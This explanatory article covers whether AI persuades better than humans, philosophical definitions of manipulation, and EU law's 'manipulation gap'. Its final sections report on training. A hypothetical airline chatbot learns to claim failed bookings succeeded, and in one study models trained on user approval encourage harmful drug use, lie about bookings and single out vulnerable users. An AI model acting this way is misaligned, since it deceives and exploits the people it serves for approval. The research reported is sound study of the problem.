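# Whether AI persuades and manipulates people more effectively than humans do, and the argument for a "manipulation gap"

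## The question and how persuasion is measured

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe or do by communicating with them. Advertisers, campaigners, charities and governments have long paid people to persuade, and chatbots now do some of this work. A chatbot is a large language model (a system that produces text) that a company offers to the public as a conversation partner. Hundreds of millions of people talk to one every week. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that leading chatbots changed the political opinions of paid volunteers in typed conversations more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. There is little evidence of comparable effects on elections or public opinion. At least one legal scholar argues that European law leaves much harmful influence unregulated.

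This debate involves three questions, and people often answer one with evidence about another. The first is whether AI persuades better than people do, which can be measured by giving both the same task and comparing the results. The second is whether the persuasion is manipulation, which depends on how it works. Manipulation is, roughly, influence that uses neither force nor reasons a person can inspect and reject, and that most people think is wrong. The third is whether the law covers the harmful part of this persuasion, which depends on what the statutes prohibit and how courts and regulators read them.

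How well an AI persuades people doesn't settle whether it manipulates them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises an experiment in which GPT-4 argued with people who believed conspiracy theories and lowered their belief by 16.5 points, an effect that lasted at least two months. Few people would call this strong persuasion manipulation or want a law against it. A companion app whose chatbot pleads with lonely users not to log off would be a weak persuader if it kept only one user in fifty online, but it could still reasonably be called manipulative.

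The Safety Report also blurs the questions. It distinguishes manipulation from honest, rational argument and warns that researchers disagree about where the line falls. Yet its table of experiments, labelled "manipulation capabilities", includes the conspiracy study, which it notes was arguably beneficial persuasion. The experiments themselves are part of the problem. The review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) points out that a person or chatbot told to change someone's mind will probably mix fair arguments with unfair ones, and the resulting score does not separate the two.

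The phrase "manipulation gap" comes from *The AI Act Manipulation Gap* (Boine, 2025), an article about the European Union's AI Act. Article 5 of the Act lists prohibited practices, including certain kinds of manipulation, and Boine argues that the list is too narrow. She uses "manipulation gap" to mean the set of manipulative AI practices that the Act fails to prohibit. This legal gap is separate from any difference in persuasive skill between AI and people, and either could exist without the other.

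Warnings about persuasive AI predate the evidence. Two years before the release of ChatGPT, Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, speculated about software that would find the most convincing case for any conclusion. He expected slow progress, improving defences, and some but not massive damage to collective reasoning. In her 2021 essay *Risks from AI persuasion*, Beth Barnes gave numbers she called "very made-up": a 15% chance that "highly competent persuasion" would become feasible at least a year before AI capable of long-range strategic planning, and a 30% chance of a companion bot as appealing as a charismatic partner. In March 2023, Burtell and Woodside warned in *Artificial Influence* (2023) that widespread, highly persuasive AI could contribute to people losing control of their own future. The best-known forecast came that October from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI,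 who expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion" long before it surpassed people in general intelligence (Lee, 2023, *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*). The technology site The Decoder, in *OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of AI's "superhuman persuasion" in 2023* (2025), concluded that 2025 had proved him right. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that AI beats experts in studies but finds no sign of such power in elections or propaganda campaigns.

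### Chatbots and post-training

Developers build a chatbot in stages. In pre-training, they run an enormous amount of text through a neural network and adjust the strengths of its internal connections until it predicts text well. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with a broad store of information but no particular conversational style. Developers add the style in post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model further on examples of the output they want. In reinforcement learning, they score the model's outputs, often based on the preferences of human raters, and train it to produce more of the kinds that score well. The company then builds the model into a product with a chat window, filters and perhaps web access, and can add written instructions, called a prompt, that steer its replies.

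Post-training matters for persuasion in two ways, one of them accidental. People tend to prefer answers that please them, so a model that learns from their ratings may learn to flatter or mislead. Barnes raised this worry in 2021, and the Safety Report repeats it with support from later studies.

The other is deliberate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of training models to be persuasive. The researchers fine-tuned models on a selection from the 9,000 most persuasive dialogues of an earlier experiment, so that the models would copy what had worked. They also used 56,283 conversations to build a reward model, a second model that predicts how much a reply will shift the other person's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted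 shift. Neither method requires a very large model, and some of the open models that researchers can adapt in this way will run on a laptop.

In this field's results, "AI" means a particular model with particular post-training and instructions. In both the *Levers* experiments and the contest with expert humans, the model had instructions to persuade. A chatbot answering an ordinary question about tax policy has no such instructions, so its influence could be smaller or have no consistent direction.

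### How a persuasion experiment works

The contest with expert humans follows what is now the standard design. A participant first rates agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100. In this study, the rating was the average of three such items on one of ten British policy issues. Software then randomly assigns the participant to a chatbot, a human persuader or a control group. A typed conversation of two to ten turns follows, where a turn is one message from the participant and one reply. The median conversation lasted six turns and fourteen minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or a machine. Afterwards, the participant rates the same statement again.

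Random assignment makes the comparison fair because, with enough people, the groups will be alike on average in age, politics, stubbornness and everything else, including traits nobody measured. The control group accounts for drift in people's answers. Someone who rates a statement twice in twenty minutes may give a different number the second time because the question made them think, or because they were careless the first time. In this study the control group also chatted with an AI, but about a neutral, non-political topic, so both groups had the experience of talking to a chatbot. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings.

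Suppose a thousand people rate how much they agree with the statement "The city should charge cars to enter the centre". Half then talk to a chatbot that argues for the charge, and the other half discuss gardening with a chatbot.

| Invented data | Average before | Average after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot argues for the charge (500 people) | 50 | 59 |
| Chatbot discusses gardening (500 people) | 50 | 51 |

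The persuasive effect is 59 − 51 = 8 percentage points rather than 9, because the gardeners moved by one point without hearing any argument. The effect is an average, so it doesn't show what percentage of people changed their minds. Everyone might have moved by 8 points, or a tenth of the group might have moved by 80 and the rest not at all.

A different sample of a thousand people would have produced a slightly different estimate, and a confidence interval expresses how much such estimates tend to vary. If the final ratings in each group have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 25 points, the standard error of the difference is √(25²/500 + 25²/500), or about 1.6 points. The 95% confidence interval is the 8-point estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or roughly 4.9 to 11.1 points. With only 50 people in each group, the interval for the same estimate would be −1.8 to 17.8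 points, which includes zero, so the data would be compatible with no effect.

Asking for a rating before the conversation also makes the estimate more precise. Much of the spread in final ratings comes from the views people arrived with, and analysts can subtract that part. If first and final ratings correlate at 0.8, this reduces the spread from 25 points to 15, and the interval for the large experiment narrows to about 6.1 to 9.9.

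The 95% in a 95% confidence interval describes the method. If researchers repeated the experiment endlessly and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* lists among the most common misreadings the claim that the true effect has a 95% chance of lying inside a particular interval.

To compare AI with people, researchers subtract the human effect from the AI effect. If a chatbot's effect is 8 points and a human persuader's is 5, the chatbot leads by 3, and that lead needs its own interval. In the expert study, AI led elite debaters by 4.6 points, with an interval from 3.1 to 6.1, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. Many well-known experiments, including four of the seven in the Safety Report's table, had no human persuaders, so they show that AI can persuade but not whether a person would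 have done as well. When a study does include people, their skill and preparation matter, because an unprepared online survey worker is easier to beat than a debating champion with three weeks' notice.

### Attitude, action and durability

Most experiments measure an attitude a minute or so after the conversation ends, because that is cheap and quick. Barnes noted early on that such a measure is short-term and that people do not always believe what they say they believe. Burtell and Woodside drew on a distinction made by the psychologist Carl Hovland and colleagues in 1953, who defined an opinion as the answer someone usually gives to a question and an attitude as a leaning towards or away from something. By those definitions, a rating from 0 to 100 is closer to an opinion, though researchers today call it an attitude.

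Studies need a separate test to measure whether persuasion leads people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots urge people to sign real British petitions. Participants counted as signing only if they said they were willing, went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive emails from the organisation and clicked to sign. In the larger of two experiments, talking with a chatbot raised the signing rate 19.7 percentage points above the control group's.

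A percentage point here is one more signer in every hundred people. In the invented example, a point was one step on an agreement scale, and in the expert study's test of charitable giving, it was a penny out of a £1 bonus. These numbers alone don't show whether 19.7 points of signing is more persuasion than 8 points of agreement.

The petition experiments also compared effects on attitudes and on signing across different models and instructions. The versions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation was 0.05 across fifteen conditions in one experiment and 0.18 across eight in the other, and neither was distinguishable from zero. With so few conditions, and with little variation in the effect on signing in the second experiment, these tests could have missed a modest link. Still, an exploratory analysis suggests why the outcomes might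 diverge. Attitudes changed mainly among people who did not yet support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did, who didn't need persuading but may not have signed yet. Studies of whether AI can get people to act therefore need to measure action, because ranking chatbots by their effect on opinions could mislead.

Researchers measure durability by surveying participants again later. *Levers* did so after a month and found that between 36% and 42% of the original effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained. The expert study followed up five to ten months after the conversations, when the chatbots' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The two studies used different models and issues, so their results can't be combined into a single decay curve. Some participants also drop out before a follow-up, so the expert study calculated both the 12.9 and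 1.9 figures from only the conversations whose participants came back. This prevented a change in who answered from being mistaken for a change in opinion.

How much it matters that persuasion fades depends on the persuader's purpose. A change of opinion that lasts a week is enough to swing a vote held a few days later, and a signature stays on a petition after the signer has lost interest. Barnes observed that a persuader doesn't need to convince anyone permanently if the person comes back before the effect wears off. People do return to chatbots, often daily, and a follow-up to a single conversation cannot measure the effect of these repeated conversations.

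## What separates manipulation from legitimate persuasion

A change in someone's rating doesn't show how the persuader caused it, and people who call an influence manipulative are usually objecting to the method. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, opens with a man, Irving, who wants a woman, Tonya, to change her plans. He has tried reasoning with her and failed, and he won't use force. He could still charm her, exaggerate the advantages of his idea, make her feel guilty, nag her, threaten to sulk, or undermine her confidence in her judgement until she relies on his. Most people would call any of these manipulation, although nagging and exaggeration work quite differently.

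The obvious feature these tactics share is that Irving neither forces Tonya nor reasons with her, but that isn't enough to define manipulation. Someone who wears a good suit to a job interview also neither threatens nor argues, since dressing well for one morning is poor evidence of anything, yet hardly anyone calls this manipulative. Philosophers have therefore looked for a further feature that manipulation has and wearing the suit lacks.

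Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, report an argument from the philosopher Allen Wood against treating wrongness as the feature that separates manipulation from legitimate persuasion. People explain what is wrong with social media by saying that it can be manipulative, and this would explain much less if "manipulative" simply meant "wrong". Sunstein (2016), in *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*, likewise distinguishes what manipulation is, what is wrong with it, and when it might be justified anyway.

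### Bypassing or subverting reason

One natural account of manipulation, that it bypasses a person's reason, excludes everything on Irving's list if taken literally. Tonya, for example, still deliberates when she feels guilty, and the guilt gives her something more to deliberate about. The account best fits subliminal advertising as people popularly imagine it, where a message too brief to notice makes cinemagoers want a Coke and they act without deliberating. Such advertising probably doesn't work, or at least not that way.

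Most versions therefore require less than a complete bypass. Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it "does not sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. He leaves "sufficiently" vague on purpose and treats manipulation as a matter of degree. *Defining Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2025) works through eight related definitions. The first is trickery that does not respect the victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. He then widens "trickery" to "influence", because some manipulation involves no trick. A person who says "I will be just devastated if you do not go to my birthday party" may be telling the truth, and a company can, without saying anything false, make an offer too complicated for customers to follow. The definition he prefers for law and policy requires an intention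 to affect thought or action and leaves out lies and deception. He admits that it is still a bit too broad. His wider definitions are too broad as well, because talking down to an adult fails to respect the adult's capacity to choose but isn't necessarily manipulative.

Emotional appeals are the standard counterexample to defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. Sunstein imagines a girl with the lead in a school play whose mother says she can't come. The girl cries and says that all the other parents will be there. Her tears move her mother without giving her an argument, so they seem to bypass her reason. But the mother should consider how much the play matters to her daughter, and sincere tears are evidence of that. If the girl is faking or exaggerating, she is manipulating her mother. The reply is that reasoning well includes responding to emotions that fit the facts. This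 covers the school play, and also gruesome photographs on cigarette packets if smoking is as dangerous as they suggest. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, we then need to say which emotional appeals fit the facts, and that is close to the question the definition was supposed to answer.

Other counterexamples do not involve emotion. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, observes that people accept much of what trusted sources tell them without consciously reasoning about it, and that rules of thumb, such as choosing the option one recognises, are often sensible. Peer pressure and charm pose the opposite problem, because they seem manipulative even though the victim is still reasoning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Massimo Renzo answers that manipulators use their victims' reasoning rather than avoiding it,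 and interfere so that the victims respond badly to the reasons they have. This account covers peer pressure, but it remains unclear whether the relevant reasons are the ones Tonya would recognise, the ones that would serve her best, or moral ones, and the choice can affect whether a given case counts as manipulation.

### Hidden influence

The most influential account in writing about technology, *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2018), defines manipulation as hidden influence, "the covert subversion of another person's decision-making power". A companion article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), adds that the manipulator targets and exploits the other person's vulnerabilities as a decision-maker. An influence is hidden if people aren't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. For example, a shop might work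 out from your browsing that you are in a hurry and put the more expensive items first without telling you, so you can't correct for it.

Open guilt trips are a problem for the view that manipulation must be hidden. Sunstein recalls that his grandmother, hoping for a visit, told his mother, "We'll probably die soon." His mother felt manipulated, though she could see exactly what was happening. Klenk adds two more examples. An estate agent fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies, which buyers may recognise as a trick and still find homely. A "roach motel" is an online subscription that is easy to start but exhausting to cancel, and people trying to leave can plainly see the difficulty.

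Some philosophers reply that manipulators must hide their intention, but not the influence itself. This fits Iago, who poses as Othello's friend while destroying him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it does not fit a teenager who nags for a new phone, because the parent knows what the teenager wants. A defender could consistently classify nagging and guilt-tripping as pressure rather than manipulation, but most people who complain of a guilt trip would say they had been manipulated.

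The account also needs to specify what must be hidden. Klenk asks whether it is the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism or how the message was produced. If hiding how a message was produced is enough, every undeclared AI message is manipulative, however good its arguments, and the undeclared chatbots in the contest with expert humans manipulated everyone they talked to. Klenk also has a moral objection. If revealing an influence stops it from being manipulation, the natural remedy is to train potential victims to spot it. But a notice explaining that a subscription is hard to cancel does not make it easier to cancel, and it might be better to regulate the people responsible.

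### Trickery, pressure and mistakes

The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions each have standards, and that manipulating people means trying to make them fall short of those standards. A belief falls short if it is false, attention if it is on what matters less to the decision, and an emotion if it is wrong for the situation. Iago is a model manipulator on this account because he gives Othello false beliefs and a jealousy that the facts don't warrant. This trickery account handles emotional appeals better than the bypassing account does. Frightening people about a danger they have underestimated brings their fear closer to what it should be, so it isn't manipulation.

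Supporters of the account disagree about whose standards apply. Suppose a campaigner sincerely believes a false health scare and frightens parents with it. Noggle held in 1996 that manipulation depends on the influencer's own view of which beliefs and fears are faulty, so the campaigner manipulates nobody. Sunstein thinks the test should be whether the fear is in fact faulty, so the campaigner does manipulate the parents. The philosopher Anne Barnhill added that the fault must typically be against the victim's interests, but Sunstein objects that a salesman can manipulate you into buying a car you go on to enjoy.

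Threatening to sulk is a harder case for the trickery account. Tonya correctly believes that Irving will sulk and that it will be unpleasant, so he hasn't given her a false belief or an unfitting emotion. For tactics like this, other philosophers have described manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. In an early version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King imagined a doctor who makes it clear that she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best course, but takes it to stay on good terms with her. Refusing would have been awkward, but he could have done it, so she didn't coerce him.

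Pressure doesn't explain all manipulation either, because a conjuror's misdirection or a misleading advert puts no pressure on anyone. Most writers who discuss pressure accept this and treat it as one kind of manipulation among others. The simplest way to combine the accounts is to list them as alternatives, as Joel Rudinow did in 1978 when he defined manipulation as influencing someone by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. Klenk argues that such definitions keep the false positives of every alternative and never explain what the alternatives have in common. An engineer told to prevent "manipulation" under such a definition would also have to ask which kind, because a disclaimer might help against hidden influence but do nothing about pressure.

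By 2020 Noggle had revised his account of manipulation to cover pressure as well as trickery. *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (Noggle, 2026) sets out the main elements of the resulting theory, which he also defended in a 2025 book. He argues that manipulators get people to make mistakes. In trickery, the mistake is a faulty belief, emotion or other mental state. In pressure, it is a failure of will. For example, Tonya judges that she should stick to her plan even if Irving sulks, but then gives in just to make him stop. The theory works only if victims of pressure act against their own better judgement. If a quiet week matters more to Tonya than her plan, she makes no mistake by giving in, yet Irving still seems to have manipulated her.

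### Indifference to reasons

In Klenk's own account, people manipulate when they want their influence to succeed and choose their method for some purpose other than revealing reasons to the other person. A teacher may pick an example because it shows why a theorem is true, whereas a fraudster who writes to a parent posing as their child in distress picks whatever message gets the money, and would have sent an honest one if that worked better.

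The account is most useful in cases where nobody meant to trick anyone. Many companies use software that shows different versions of a web page to different visitors and automatically keeps the version that sells most. That version may well contain something like a roach motel, even though the site's owner wanted only sales and never looked at how the page achieved them. For Klenk, that carelessness is enough to make it manipulation. By this criterion, the *Levers* chatbots that sent whichever draft had the highest predicted effect also selected their messages manipulatively, even when every sentence in the chosen draft was true. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine's function can take the place of a human intention.

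The criterion appears to cover the interview suit too, since the candidate also chose it for its effect. Klenk himself worries that it covers far more. Developers build language models to produce plausible text, so all their output might count as indifferent to reasons, and the account could not then distinguish good applications from bad ones. He suggests comparing what a system said with what it would have said if it had aimed to reveal reasons to this particular user. A large difference would suggest indifference, and many everyday chatbot answers would presumably show only a small one. But the comparison requires knowing what revealing reasons consists of, which Klenk leaves for later work.

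### Four cases

The accounts come apart when applied to things a chatbot might actually do:

- A campaign's chatbot gives a voter five accurate arguments for a congestion charge and none against it.
- Another campaign's chatbot makes thirty factual claims in a few minutes, more than anyone could check in the time.
- A companion chatbot tells a user who is about to log off that it feels sad.
- An insurer's chatbot has inferred that a customer worries about illness, and opens with a story about cancer.

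Defenders of each account might contest some of the verdicts below, which apply their criteria to cases they did not discuss.

| Account | One-sided argument | Flood of claims | Sad chatbot | Message tuned to anxiety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subverting reason | Only if the omissions prevent a proper choice | Yes | Yes, if the sadness is fake | Yes, if fear crowds out thought |
| Hidden influence | No, if the voter knows who runs the chatbot | No | No | Yes, if the customer doesn't know why she got it |
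| Trickery | Only if it leaves a false picture | Yes, if quantity passes for quality | Yes, if the user feels unwarranted guilt | Yes, if the fear exceeds the danger |
| Pressure | No | Only if it wears the voter down | Yes | Only if it makes refusing hard |
| Indifference | Yes, if the selection rule was "whatever works" | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, if the line is there to keep users online | Yes, if the story is there because it frightens her |

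The one-sided argument is the most innocent of the four. Barristers argue one side, and everyone in court knows it. But true statements can mislead. One of Sunstein's test cases is a campaign advert with quotations that are accurate but out of context. His 2015 article also accepts that even a compulsory label can reasonably be called manipulative if it fixes people's attention on one aspect of a product. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) similarly lists cherry-picking as a persuasive mechanism because it draws people away from facts that may matter more. Much depends on whether people will hear the other side from someone else. In court the opposing barrister supplies it, but a person who puts all her questions to one chatbot may never hear it.

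The flood of claims may have the form of reasoning without being usable as reasoning. El-Sayed and colleagues class rational arguments as manipulation masked as rational persuasion when they are made in a language or technical vocabulary that the audience can't understand. Thirty claims in a few minutes come close to that, because the voter understands each one but can't assess them together. Sunstein's overcomplicated offer works the same way. But the chatbot's claims stay on the screen, so the voter can look them up later. People also rely on experts whose facts they never check, which is sensible when the experts are reliable. The case against the flood is therefore much stronger if many of the claims are false.

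As with the girl and the school play, the question about the sad chatbot is whether the user learns anything from its sadness. El-Sayed and colleagues hold that AI systems have no emotions or bonds, so their displays of feeling always risk deceiving people. If that's right, the chatbot's sadness is fake. Someone less sure about machine feelings could still object that the company put the line there to keep people in the app. Only the hidden-influence account doesn't count the plea as manipulation, because the user can read it. But a supporter of that account who looks for hidden intentions would ask whether the user knows what the plea is for.

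In the insurance case, tailoring the message to the customer is less of a problem than it seems. El-Sayed and colleagues rank personalisation as the least risky of their six groups of mechanisms, below deception, manipulative strategies and even rapport-building. Good advisers also fit their arguments to the person, for example by suggesting a break to someone with a history of burnout. The researchers worry that personalisation makes other tactics more effective, such as fearmongering aimed at someone prone to anxiety. An anxious customer who is at high risk and has no cover may be glad of the message, but if her risk is ordinary, the insurer is using her anxiety to sell her something.

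Nearly all of these verdicts depend on facts that a transcript doesn't contain, such as how great the danger is, what the user knew and why the system used those words. Klenk gives the example "you promised to give it to me!", which could be a guilt trip or a fair complaint. Software that scans conversations for manipulative language can therefore find tactics that often accompany manipulation, but it can't determine whether manipulation took place.

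Some philosophers conclude that manipulation has no single definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shlomo Cohen treats it as a cluster of features, so cases resemble the clearest examples to varying degrees, with no sharp boundary. Jongepier and Klenk borrow the comparison that geologists can study mountains without agreeing on where hills stop. For practical purposes, Barnhill recommends naming the particular feature that people object to and asking whether it is objectionable. For example, no one needs a theory of manipulation to assess the complaint that the companion chatbot claims a feeling it doesn't have in order to stop people leaving.

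### Why manipulation is wrong, and whether it always is

Harm is the most obvious explanation of what makes manipulation wrong, but it can't be the whole explanation, because most people think there is something wrong with manipulating others even for their own good. Manipulators usually want something, and they usually harm their victims to get it. Sunstein, drawing on John Stuart Mill, argues that people generally know their own interests best, so choices that someone else has engineered will tend to serve that person instead. He treats this as a rule of thumb that can fail when the manipulator is well informed and means well.

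Susser and colleagues argue that hidden influence wrongs people more deeply by undermining their autonomy, their ability to govern their own lives, than by losing them money. Klenk and Hancock (2019) reply in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that a person can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous, so anyone who says that manipulative technology reduces autonomy needs evidence that it does. The philosopher Sarah Buss had earlier argued that victims of manipulation still make their own choices, that much manipulation is benign, and that courtship might not survive without it. Defenders of the autonomy view can answer that false beliefs make it harder for people to achieve the goals they have chosen, which reduces one kind of autonomy. That answer applies much better to trickery than to an open guilt trip, which need not create any false beliefs.

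Disrespect explains what is wrong in more of the cases. Claudia Mills, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wrote that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". Sunstein's definitions already include this wrong. It also fits Klenk's account, since someone who would use any lever that worked is treating the other person as a machine. Renzo extends the idea to well-meant manipulation, which he thinks still imposes the manipulator's ends on people who should be free to decide whether and how to pursue their own. Manipulation by pressure may need a different explanation. Patricia Greenspan suggests that immoral manipulation breaks the terms of a particular relationship. This seems right about the doctor, since her patient came for medical advice and she responded with her own feelings.

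Two other views explain the wrong differently. Noggle argues that manipulation is bad because it leads people into mistakes, and mistakes are bad, but victims often feel violated, not just mistaken. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation isn't wrong in itself, and that when it is wrong, it always infringes some other right. Her critics want her to identify that right in every clear case, on grounds independent of her theory.

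Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong all things considered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who tricks a terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. Many would call this manipulation *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it counts against what the interrogator does but can be outweighed, in this case by saving lives. On this view, he should still prefer an honest method if one would work as well. Others think there is only a presumption against manipulation, which disappears in some settings, such as when a footballer feints to fool a defender. Jongepier and Klenk mention a politician whom we might even applaud for silencing a heckler by skilful manipulation instead of calling security. Cohen denies that manipulation is even typically bad, since he counts as manipulation many of the small things people do to put one another at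 ease.

Consent might matter too. Klenk notes that some people may willingly adopt a health assistant that uses manipulative tactics, and leaves open whether their consent makes the tactics acceptable. A smoker who asks an app to frighten her out of smoking has a better claim to have consented than someone who only accepted its terms and conditions.

### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

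El-Sayed and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, distinguish two kinds of harm that persuasion can cause. Outcome harm results from what people go on to believe or do. Process harm is the damage that the method of persuasion does to their autonomy or the integrity of their thinking. Rational persuasion causes no process harm if the audience can follow it, but it can still cause outcome harm. For example, an AI system might give someone excellent reasons to eat more healthily, and the person might go on to develop an eating disorder. Manipulation always involves process harm, so a system that tricked the same person into a better diet would have done her some harm even if her health improved.

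Under one definition, output is manipulative if it (1) is likely to convince people to shape, reinforce or change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences, (2) does so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, and (3) does so in ways likely to undermine or degrade their decision-making. This definition draws on both the hidden-influence and the bypassing accounts, but it does not require the influence to be hidden.

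The paper recommends that developers pay more attention to process, mainly because outcomes vary so much from person to person. Encouragement to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight, and a developer can't foresee every case. Company policies already forbid some content, such as encouragement to self-harm, because of its likely outcomes, but few rules deal with process. A manipulated person is also more likely to choose badly, so preventing process harm should prevent some outcome harm.

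El-Sayed and colleagues also cite widespread consensus against the process harms of manipulation, but this reason is less convincing. People can disagree widely about which processes count as manipulation, as the four chatbots show, though they may well agree that manipulation is bad. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to sustain in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound evidence about exercise and shames clients about their bodies in the same session.

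Whether the harm of manipulation lies in its outcome or in the process matters a great deal for the companion chatbot. A user who stays online ten minutes longer because the chatbot said it was sad has lost very little, and a rule that requires serious harm might never apply to her case. If the harm lies in the process, the company has already harmed her by the time she decides to stay.

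## Whether a system without human intentions can manipulate

Noggle holds that every manipulator is trying to get someone to make a mistake, as Iago does when he tries to make Othello jealous. But software can steer people in ways that nobody chose. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a blog post about a philosophical paper called *Manipulative Machines*, describes a hypothetical engineer at Instagram who builds an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that people will find interesting. The algorithm measures interest by viewing time and clicks. After some training, it shows Americans of all political views far-right videos urging insurrection, alongside advertisements for guns. Sympathetic viewers keep clicking, and so do appalled viewers who can't look away. Something seems to have manipulated the appalled viewers, although the engineer only expected to show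 people things they already liked.

The algorithm's own intentions are no easier to identify. Tarsney (2024) points out in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* that philosophers disagree about whether present AI systems have beliefs or intentions, and that even if they agreed, it would be hard to tell which ones a given system had. People can guess each other's motives because they share a psychology and have long experience of it, but neither helps with a language model. A definition of manipulation that requires intention therefore leaves many cases undecided. This also matters in law, because Article 5 of the AI Act uses the word "purposefully".

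### How optimisation selects manipulative behaviour

Optimisation here means adjusting a system to raise a number, such as clicks, sales or thumbs-up ratings. The system produces varied outputs, partly at random. Software records which ones got the desired response, makes similar outputs more common, and repeats the process. It doesn't record why people responded, so a customer who bought for a good reason counts the same as one who was tricked.

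Suppose an airline's chatbot sometimes fails to book a ticket. At first it admits the failure 99 times in 100, and once in 100, by chance, it tells the customer that the booking went through. Customers give a thumbs-up to 20% of the honest replies and 80% of the false ones, because they can't yet tell that those are false. If each round of training makes the chatbot imitate the replies that earned a thumbs-up, the odds of a false reply quadruple every round, from 1:99 to 4:99 to 16:99. The share of false replies reaches 14% after two rounds, 72% after four and 91% after five, even though nobody told the chatbot to lie.

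This result depends on the invented numbers. It requires that the lie appears at least occasionally, scores better than honesty, and isn't filtered out. If customers checked their email for a ticket before rating the chatbot, honest answers would score higher.

Developers know about the problem. *RLNVR* (2025), which describes a method for training language models on real engagement data, warns that a model trained on engagement alone may learn to write clickbait, and recommends adding measures of quality and human review. Companies also routinely train models on users' reactions. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) notes that developers repeatedly retrain many models on new user feedback, and cites OpenAI's 2025 disclosure about sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them.

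### Training a chatbot on approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether this kind of selection happens in language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. After each batch of conversations, the researchers trained the model towards what users had liked and away from what they had disliked, until the ratings stopped rising. They used about 128,000 opening situations of four types, and conversations lasted only one or two turns.

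| Situation | What simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a ticket when the booking tool fails | Not hearing about an error | Say the booking had succeeded, or discourage the trip |
| Advice on a harmful first step, such as smoking | The good experience they had after taking the step | Leave out the drawbacks |
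| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the model behaved well in nearly all of these situations, apart from some of the advice cases. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, changed in the same way.

The researchers then tested what happens when only some users reward bad behaviour. In the therapy conversations, they made some simulated users gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the rest independent-minded. Even when only 2% were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others appropriate advice. Training selects the behaviour that scores highest with each kind of user the model can tell apart. The model could distinguish them by other differences in background, even when no description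 called the user gullible.

Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding safety examples to the training data did little, even when they made up 75% of it. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and began to discourage customers with lines such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change, and they showed none when 2% of users were vulnerable.

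The experiment is good evidence of what optimisation does when ratings are exploitable, but much weaker evidence of how often ratings are exploitable. Williams and colleagues chose situations where they expected trouble and wrote the prompts that made simulated users reward it. They also describe the advice setup as unrealistic. These limitations matter less given their result about the 2%, because a few exploitable users may be enough for a model to learn to manipulate.

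Later work used more commercial goals. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to write sales pitches, election messages and social-media posts, using the versions that a simulated audience of 20 characters preferred. Across two models, two training methods and five measures of misleading, populist or harmful content, the rate rose in 18 of 20 comparisons, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. The headline percentages make the changes look larger than they were. For example, a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media was a rise from 1.66% to 4.79% of one model's posts. The other model's rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53% under the same method. After training, one model misrepresented products in 1.43% of its pitches, up from 0.91%, but won almost no extra sales. Real people preferred the other model's trained pitches to its untrained ones in 520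 of 925 comparisons.

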